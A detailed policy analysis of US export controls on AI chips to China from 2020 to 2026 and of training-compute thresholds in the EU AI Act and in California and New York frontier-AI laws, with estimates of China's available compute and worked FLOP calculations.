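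Ben Buchanan's 2020 article in Foreign Affairs combined the technical argument for the importance of compute with the argument that its supply could be controlled. He cited GPT-3 and the 300,000-fold growth in compute, but not the scaling laws. He granted that China did well in data and algorithms, but argued that the United States and its allies could slow its AI development by cutting off chips or the machines that make them. Japan, the Netherlands and the United States held more than 90 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment, while China imported 84 percent of its chips, and foreign companies made half of those produced in China.

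Buchanan correctly wrote that GPT-3's data and algorithm would have been useless without its computing power, but this doesn't show that compute mattered more, because the compute would have been just as useless without the data. The case for acting on compute rested on the supply chain, and Buchanan's position there was more cautious than later policy. He warned that export controls on chips might have diminishing returns, because a lack of Western competition could help China build its own industry. He thought limits on chipmaking equipment were the most promising option, and that the time to impose them was running out.

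Others reached similar conclusions. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose immigration proposals mostly failed, also called in March 2021 for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In his ChinaTalk interview, Buchanan said that his like-minded colleagues Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Khan and Teddy Collins joined the White House with him in 2021. Transformer, citing WIRED, attributes the main work on the controls to people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Matheny, Chhabra and Buchanan.

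The idea thus entered government mostly through the administration's appointees. Buchanan said Jake Sullivan, the national security advisor, gave the group "a lot of rope" while most officials were occupied with COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine. The agencies still had to agree. At one meeting a colleague told Buchanan that he had worked out the theory, but that they were now dealing with practice. Buchanan thought a decision to cut off the world's most populous country from an important technology should be difficult.

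Officials also had a legal tool available. In 2020 the Trump administration had cut the Chinese company Huawei off from TSMC by claiming authority over chips that foreign factories made with American technology. McGuire described the group's contribution as extending that logic from one company to a whole country, for certain kinds of chips.

### How sure they were

Buchanan and McGuire, the members who have described the group's thinking in most detail, are assessing their own policy. Buchanan disclosed in his interview that he advises Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, co-wrote the 2020 scaling-laws paper and has called for tighter export controls. McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, also wants tighter controls.

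Buchanan recalled that the scaling laws convinced him between 2018 and 2020 that compute was "the fulcrum". He arrived at the White House with hypotheses he thought were sound but "couldn't prove to anyone", and he now considers them proved. McGuire recalled more doubt. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* (2026), he said the group theorized in 2021 and 2022 that the scaling laws would hold, making AI far more powerful and compute far more important. Some colleagues were "100% convinced", while McGuire thought it was a strong possibility but not guaranteed. He said everyone in the group expected the controls to be worthwhile whether or not the scaling laws held.

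McGuire's version is probably the better guide to what the group believed at the time. People tend to remember being surer than they were of predictions that came true, but he admits to doubts that make his foresight look less impressive. The scaling laws also left room for doubt in 2021. Kaplan and colleagues measured loss rather than usefulness, and their largest models had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger and worked well, but it was one case. The administration issued the controls a month before ChatGPT came out, so the group can't have been responding to the public excitement that followed.

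Officials who believed compute gave countries an advantage still had to decide how to use it. McGuire's interviewer, Sebastian Mallaby, suggested that Washington could have offered to manage AI jointly with Beijing and keep it from terrorists and rogue states. McGuire said the group had considered this and rejected it because they thought the United States could get and keep a large lead, and because they did not expect China to cooperate in good faith. In his view, Chinese leaders see arms control as something Americans used to weaken the Soviet Union.

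### What officials told the public

In September 2022, Sullivan called it a national security imperative to secure "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. BIS gave narrower reasons in the legal documents. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), it described its targets as certain "high-end chips used in military applications". In the rule itself, BIS (2022) cited China's military modernization, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses.

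This fits Buchanan's recollection that officials justified the controls with nuclear weapons and code-breaking, but AI was also part of the public case. Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), a law firm's summary, notes that BIS listed AI applications alongside supercomputing among the uses of advanced chips. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS at the time, later explained the decision in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, saying that AI would drive future military operations. Outside analysts quickly understood this, as the title of CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* shows. Officials presented AI as an existing military tool, while the group's private theory was about systems much more capable than any that existed in 2022.

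Accounts differ on how capable officials expected those systems to be. Transformer argues that fear of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, partly drove the controls, along with the belief that the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage. McGuire denied that the group's thinking depended on a sudden explosion of AI progress, and said the group wanted the largest possible lead however capable the models became. The timing mostly supports McGuire on the first round of controls, because Transformer itself describes these fears as growing among senior officials after ChatGPT's release, which came after the October 2022 rule took effect. Transformer's account may better explain the later controls.

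## Compute in export controls, 2022 to 2026

Export law normally covers goods that leave the country, but most advanced AI chips are American designs made in Taiwan. The October 2022 controls therefore relied on the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a foreign-made chip needs an American license if it is going to a restricted buyer and the factory used certain American software, know-how or machines. Nearly every advanced factory depends on American machines, so TSMC needs a license from BIS to sell certain chips to Chinese customers. If TSMC did not comply, BIS could stop American suppliers from selling it equipment. The rule gives the United States legal authority over TSMC, which is one of Farrell and Newman's conditions for using a chokepoint.

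The foreign direct product rule dates from 1959, but BIS first aimed it at a single company in 2020. In May 2019 BIS had put Huawei on its Entity List, which names organizations that can't receive American goods without a license. TSMC kept making Huawei's chips, because the listing reached foreign products only if American content made up more than a quarter of their value. In May 2020 BIS extended the rule to chips that Huawei designed, and in August to chips that Huawei bought from anyone else. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September.

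### The first limits and the chips Nvidia built to fit them

BIS rates chips by total processing performance, or TPP, which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,800. Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a license for China if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS included the link speed because developers split a large model across thousands of chips, which sit idle while they wait for one another's results. The rule also restricted equipment for Chinese factories that made advanced logic and memory chips. The rule applied to the whole country because, as CSIS explained, China's policy of military-civil fusion made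 it impossible to cut off the military alone.

Nvidia lowered the speed of the links between chips to 400 gigabytes per second and sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the A100 and H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year before BIS stopped the sales. CSIS faults BIS for putting too much weight on link speed, which a manufacturer could understate or make adjustable after the sale, and for underestimating how far a developer could get by using large numbers of weaker chips.

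In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the link-speed test with one based on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Any data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a license, as did any with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Without the density test, a manufacturer could have avoided the rule by dividing a powerful chip into smaller ones for the buyer to connect. For example, a quarter of an H100, which has an area of 814 square millimeters, would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the main limit, but would still need a license because its density would be 19.4. A lower tier of controls began at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of 3.2 or more.

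| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB per second) | Performance density | License needed for China, 2022 rule | License needed for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the new limits. It is a full-size chip with most of its arithmetic switched off, which puts its TPP 32 points below the lower tier and keeps its density low. It has about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic performance but moves data in and out of memory faster, which TPP doesn't measure. A model spends much of its time reading its weights from memory when it answers a question, and ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for that work. By April 2025 Chinese customers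 had bought about 1.5 million H20s.

### Memory, machines and a cap for every country

In December 2024 BIS restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Three companies, two in South Korea and one in the United States, made almost all of it. The restriction covered HBM stacks sold separately, which hurt Huawei, but Nvidia could still sell China its H20 chip with the memory already inside. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* also extended American jurisdiction to more chipmaking machines made abroad. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, the rule added 140 organizations to the Entity List and exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that had adopted similar controls.

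The 2022 equipment rule was meant to hold Chinese factories at 14 to 16 nanometers, but in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer processor from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. (Smaller numbers mean denser circuits.) The limits still slowed SMIC. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, expects that without the most advanced lithography machines SMIC will not get beyond a 5-nanometer equivalent until at least the end of the decade. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fits about twice as many transistors into the same area.

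The Biden administration's last major rule extended licensing to most of the world. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, put countries into tiers. Close allies could buy freely, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained cut off. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), each country in the middle tier, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, could import chips with a total processing performance of 790 million (about 50,000 H100s) between 2025 and 2027. A country could double its cap by aligning its controls with those of the United States, and could exceed it by using cloud companies that the American government had vetted. The rule also required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models.

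The Diffusion Rule was meant to prevent Chinese companies from using other countries to get computing power they could not buy at home. In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent agreed to rent 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips from a Japanese cloud provider. Each does about 2.5 times the arithmetic of an H100, so the contract was equivalent to about 37,500 H100s, or three-quarters of a middle-tier country's cap for three years. The cap would not have applied to Japan, which was in the top tier.

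In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule had also moved an older requirement, a license for deliveries anywhere in the world to companies based in China, to a different part of the regulations. Exporters then asked whether that requirement still applied, and BIS confirmed in June 2026 that it did (Holland & Knight, 2026).

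### Selling chips to China again

The Trump administration first tightened the controls on China. In April 2025 it required a license to export Nvidia's H20 chip there, adding memory and link speed to the criteria for restricted chips. It reversed the decision in July, and in August Trump said Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales. China then restricted H20 imports, and sales did not resume.

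In November 2025 the Trump administration refused to let Nvidia sell China a version of Blackwell, its newest generation of chips. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) quotes Trump as saying "We will not let anybody have" the most advanced chips "other than the United States." In December he agreed to sales of the H200, a previous-generation chip that matches the H100's arithmetic performance but has more and faster memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make itself before 2028 or 2029.

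Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse applications to export advanced chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000, more than four times the 2022 limit, and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An exporter had to show that the sale would not delay orders from American customers, and shipments to China could not exceed half the number shipped within the United States. To sell China three million H200s, Nvidia would have needed to sell six million in the United States, but Epoch AI expects it to sell 5.9 million AI chips of all kinds worldwide in 2026. The cap therefore made the Council's worst case very unlikely.

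An independent laboratory also had to test samples of each shipment in the United States. The chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, therefore had to enter the United States on their way to China, and the government charged a 25 percent tariff on them. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why officials preferred an import tariff to a share of Nvidia's revenue.

For months Nvidia shipped no H200s to China. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* describes a stalemate in which American regulators required Chinese buyers to use H200s only inside China, while Beijing told its companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, arrived in August. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved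 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, puts sales for the quarter that ended on October 25 at $2.4 billion. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so Washington was not holding up these chips. On November 17 Nvidia announced, without explaining why, that it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

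### The rule of November 19, 2026

Renting was the largest gap left in the controls. BIS took the position in 2009, and again in 2014, that a company exports nothing when it lets a foreigner use its computers over the internet, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy Blackwell chips could therefore rent thousands of them in Malaysia. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly this way. Sastry and colleagues had rated compute as highly excludable, but the owners of these data centers had a strong incentive to rent it out.

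The new rule controls the chip instead of the rental. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip abroad needs a license if they know that a data center will use it to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. That group has more than 20 members, including China. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. For the H100 the calculation is:

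12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The limit for the B200 is about 300 chips. GPT-3 took 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which 758 H100s running at a third of their top speed could do in about two weeks. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take them about 15 months. The limit is therefore far below what a developer needs to train a leading model in a reasonable time, and it affects much smaller customers too. The Shanghai startup INF Tech, which Tan describes as renting about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, would be at seven or eight times the limit if its chips perform like B200s. Tencent's Japanese contract would be at about 50 times the limit.

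Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how BIS tried to prevent evasion. Data centers that share work as a single system count as one. If an operator rents Chinese customers 500 H100s in Malaysia and another 500 in Indonesia, each site is at 7.9 million TPP and needs no license. If the operator links the sites, they reach 15.8 million TPP and need one. A data center that bought its chips for local banks also needs a license before it switches enough of them to Chinese customers. Chips inside foreign-made servers also count. Data centers that already provide significant compute to such customers must get a license by mid-February 2027 or "face future export restrictions."

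The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that dealers will send them on to China. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement only, provided the exporter files reports. Oracle could still bring chips into Malaysia, but it would apparently need a license under the data-center provision if it used them to serve ByteDance above the limit. The rule also made it harder for foreign manufacturers to show that an advanced chip they make for a designer with no BIS authorization isn't a restricted AI chip. It rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

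Several gaps remain. The rule covers exports and transfers abroad, so a Chinese company can apparently still rent chips in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote use directly, and the House passed it on January 12, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. A customer could also rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers, though that would be a poor way to train one large model. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). ByteDance runs some of the world's largest recommendation systems. The same chips can train a language model, and cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what customers run, so BIS would have trouble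 checking how the chips were used.

In May, Tan called these rentals perfectly legal under American law. Morrison Foerster says BIS now makes "contestable" statements about the legal status of earlier rentals, which could lead to disputes over contracts that often run for five to seven years.

### How much compute China gets

Analysts convert chips into H100-equivalents, usually by comparing how many 8-bit operations per second each performs. ChinaTalk added up the compute that Chinese companies had obtained in four ways. Its figures for smuggling and renting come partly from Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a calculation thousands of times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain numbers to find the spread of results.

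| Source of compute | ChinaTalk's central estimate (H100-equivalents) | ChinaTalk's range | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million | Epoch AI: 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Chips from Huawei and other Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | King: 670,000 to 9 million |
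| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

Legal purchases are the best documented, because sellers report their revenue. ChinaTalk estimates that about 86 percent of that compute came from chips that Nvidia and its rival AMD had adapted to fit under the limits. A second ChinaTalk analyst reached nearly the same total by estimating how much compute China's models would need. One reader of the article pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 billion trillion operations per second at the end of 2025. If those are 16-bit operations, this equals about 1.6 million H100s, fairly close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

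To estimate smuggling, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) starts from indictments and press investigations. The largest case is an American indictment that accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The allegations total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, but most are unproven, and some of the chips may not have reached China. Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, and the result depends heavily on this guess. A separate calculation based on the number of dealers selling banned chips inside China gives a somewhat higher total. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, but its range is so wide that smuggled chips could be most of China's compute or a modest part of it. Trade statistics also suggest a problem. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that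 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

The estimate of rented compute is the weakest. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026) gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100-equivalents, based on reported deals, and an upper bound of about 9 million, which is all the compute King judged to be available for commercial rent. She thinks the true number is probably near the lower bound. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between countries. That seems wrong, because a training run happens inside the data center, so the distance to the customer matters little. Tan also gives evidence that Alibaba and ByteDance have used rented chips for such runs.

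The "Chinese companies" row includes a good deal of foreign manufacturing. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the row, and Epoch AI reports that its leading 2025 chip used processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled many of these parts, and Epoch AI expects it to use up the stockpile in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia makes the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's output would be just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, with an upper estimate of 6 percent. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei designed one version of its newest chip to use slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity. With only Chinese HBM, its output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times China's own supply of usable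 HBM in 2028, its output would reach about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

The controls restrict China's compute, although they leak badly. By ChinaTalk's figures, smuggled and rented chips make up just over half of the compute available to Chinese companies, and BIS had meant to deny them most of those chips. Counting all sources, Chinese companies have around a seventh of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers have sold. Epoch AI's import records show 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 going to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China makes. Before the controls tightened in 2023, China and the other affected countries brought in about 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue. These figures measure different things, but together they suggest that China's share fell by a lot. Chinese clusters are also smaller. Huawei's data center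 in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the largest American one.

Beijing caused some of the shortage. Chinese companies could be using the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, equal to about two-thirds of Huawei's expected output for 2026, if Beijing let the chips in. American controls explain why Chinese companies lack Blackwell chips, but they haven't fully explained the shortage of weaker chips since the second half of 2025. Tightening the controls also pushed some buyers toward smugglers. The Financial Times reported more than $1 billion of smuggled chips during the three months of 2025 when the H20 was off sale.

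### Compute, trade and bargaining

Each step in export controls can be graded by how much the belief that compute gives a country an advantage in AI influenced it. From weakest to strongest, the grades are that advocates argued this belief to officials, that officials cited it, and that officials would have acted differently without it.

| Step | Grade for the belief in compute | Main competing motive |
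|---|---|---|
| Huawei and the foreign direct product rule, 2020 | None | Security of telecom networks, evasion of sanctions |
| Chip and equipment rule, October 2022 | Strongest | Military uses other than AI |
| Performance-density rule, October 2023 | Strongest | Repairing the first rule |
| Memory rule, December 2024 | Probably strongest | Slowing China's chip industry in general |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Strongest | Getting other countries to align their controls |
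| H20 license requirement, April 2025 | Middle | Tariff dispute with China |
| H20 reversal, July 2025 | None | Rare earths, sales |
| H200 sales, January 2026 | Weakest for the decision, middle for its limits | Trade, revenue, Nvidia's lobbying |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Middle | Pressure after the Nvidia scandal |

The design of the rules is the best evidence for the strongest grades after 2022. The Diffusion Rule capped a whole country's total chips, which would make little sense to anyone who thought data or talent decided which country leads in AI. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is used mainly in AI chips, so it is also a strange target for a government worried about missiles.

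Bargaining explains the 2025 reversals better. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the return of H20 chip sales to China to negotiations over rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets. China makes 93 percent of these magnets. When BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies that autumn, China responded with broad limits on rare-earth exports. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) then suspended the extension. Tan adds that a restriction loses its bargaining value once Washington imposes it, and that this may be why two administrations left cloud rentals unrestricted for so long.

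The H200 decision is harder to classify because both sides believed that compute mattered. Nvidia argued that selling chips would keep foreign developers dependent on American technology, while opponents argued that the chips would help Chinese laboratories catch up. The January rule accommodated both views by allowing sales but limiting their number and excluding newer chips. But the decision followed a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, which suggests that the belief in compute's importance shaped the terms of sale more than the decision to sell.

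Officials did cite the belief that compute gives a country an advantage in AI as a reason for the November 2026 rule. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes its stated aim of undermining foreign companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips. The rule's timing suggests other pressures too, since it came days after Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. He had admitted an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that American officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to that scandal. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) also states, very unusually, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote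 the rule. The Treasury had led the trade talks with China, so it might have been expected to resist a measure that could upset them. China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures the next day, according to *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (EconoTimes, 2026).

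## Compute thresholds in safety regulation

Export controls limit how much compute a rival country can get. Safety laws instead set a compute threshold, a quantity of training FLOP, and require any developer whose model exceeds it to test the model, publish certain documents or report accidents. The developer may still use as much compute as it likes, and its nationality makes no difference. Supporters of such a law need only believe that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and that more capable models are more likely to cause serious harm. They needn't believe that compute decides which country leads.

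### Two designs in one European law

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act based developers' duties on how a system was used, not on the compute behind it. The final law kept the classification by use. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, the law bans uses such as social scoring and regulates "high-risk" uses such as marking exams, sorting job applications and judging who gets a loan. Most other systems face few rules or none. The 2021 text also required developers of high-risk systems to use training data that was relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. Negotiators later required developers to meet that standard only as far as possible, much as Chinese regulators softened their own rule on training data.

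This design suits supervised learning, where each system does one job. A lender's software that learned from biased loan records will treat applicants unfairly even if training it took little compute. But one language model may draft a poem, mark an exam or explain how to attack a computer network, and its developer can't know in advance how people will use it.

After ChatGPT came out, the European Parliament and the member states added a chapter on general-purpose models to the AI Act, which became law in 2024. Every provider of such a model must document it, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A model is in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since officials had no agreed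 way to measure that, the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP qualifies.

A provider can contest the presumption. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider must show that its model falls short of the most advanced ones or, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk for some other reason. Good safeguards don't count, and the duties apply while the Commission considers the case. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria that include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the dataset, and the amount of compute.

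The guidelines add a lower threshold for deciding what counts as a general-purpose model. The Commission looks for more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute and the ability to produce language, or to make images or video from text. It based this figure on eight models with roughly one billion parameters, whose training compute it estimated at between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-3, trained with 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, would qualify, but a model that can only transcribe speech would not, even if it were trained with 10^24 FLOP.

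The Act's recitals call cumulative training compute a relevant measure for identifying the most capable models, and it would be hard to explain the FLOP threshold in the statute without that belief. The belief is narrower than the one behind the chip controls, because it concerns what a model can do rather than which country is ahead.

### The American thresholds

President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, set a threshold ten times higher. It required companies to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected it and how it performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, because officials worried that a fairly small model could help someone design a pathogen. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of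 at least 10^20 operations per second, or about 101,000 H100s, also had to report them.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. It would have required developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. An earlier version would also have set up a Frontier Model Division to oversee the developers' risk assessments, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade associations opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous.

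A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter version. According to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws, all developers above the threshold must publish a report when they release a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, including their affiliates' revenue, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

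The law does not ban releasing a dangerous model. That may be why Newsom accepted the same compute threshold he had objected to before, since a badly chosen threshold does less harm when the main duty is disclosure.

New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026 to align it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's 10^26 and $500 million tests but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. An earlier State Senate draft would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have covered any model distilled from one above the compute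 threshold, however little compute the distillation took. The amended law has neither provision, and its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, compared with $10 million in the draft.

| Law | Threshold (operations) | Other test | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | Commission can add smaller models | In force |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10^23 | Must produce language, images or video | Guidance, not binding |
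| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

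### What applies in December 2026

In Europe, the newer approach of regulating models by compute took effect before most of the older approach of regulating uses. The EU AI Act's bans on certain uses have applied since February 2025, but the EU postponed the rules on high-risk uses, including the data-quality duties, weeks before they were due to apply in August 2026. Most of them will now apply from December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The National Law Review reports that AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, has until August 2028, and that the rules on general-purpose models went ahead as planned. A bank that scores loan applicants with AI therefore has no duty under the Act yet to check its training data, while the developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP already has to assess that model's risks.

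Those duties began in August 2025, although providers of models already on the market have until August 2027. The Commission has been able to enforce them, including with fines, since August 2, 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal questions on August 24, with extra questions for models with systemic risk. He represents some of the providers, and describes the AI Office as very cooperative until then.

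The US federal government has been trying to remove state thresholds. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and the department set up a task force to do so in January 2026. The law firm Alston & Bird thought that lawsuits against the RAISE Act and other state laws might follow soon. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the states' rules stand unless a court or Congress overrides them.

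Congress has considered overriding state AI laws. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a June House proposal by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would also override state laws but let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither had become law by early December. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the mixture of state laws to outlast the Democrats' midterm gains, though she thinks those gains could lead to a federal standard.

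### How a developer counts FLOP

The European guidelines allow two methods. A developer can work from its hardware with the formula

C = N × L × H × U

where C is training compute, N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed and U is the share of that peak the chips actually reach. Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 H100s, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, and achieves 40 percent of the peak:

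- 100,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3.96 × 10^19 FLOP per second
- 3.96 × 10^19 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP per day
- 10^25 ÷ (3.4 × 10^24) ≈ 2.9 days
- 10^26 ÷ (3.4 × 10^24) ≈ 29 days

The company would cross the European threshold in about three days and the American one in about a month. It would match the compute used to train GPT-3 in a little over two hours.

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. A fast training run could finish before the two weeks were up, so under the Commission's guidelines, providers should estimate their compute before they start. They can usually do so, because they have to reserve chips well ahead of a large run.

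The other method estimates compute from the model's design, using the same approximation as the GPT-3 calculation, 6 × parameters × tokens. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens, it gives 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the European threshold. A 120-billion-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens would exceed the threshold, at 1.1 × 10^25.

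The Commission accepts an estimate that is accurate to within 30 percent, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations may have used up to 1.04 × 10^25. Every operation counts equally, whereas TPP, the export-control measure, weights operations by the precision of the numbers. An H100 performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer that switched to 8-bit arithmetic and kept its chips equally busy would reach the threshold in half the time with the same hardware.

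### Synthetic data and fine-tuning

Training often has several stages, so the rules must specify which ones count. Under the Act, developers count the compute used for activities meant to improve a model before release, including generating synthetic data (training material produced by a model). If a developer keeps this data private, it must count the compute for everything it generated, including data it discarded.

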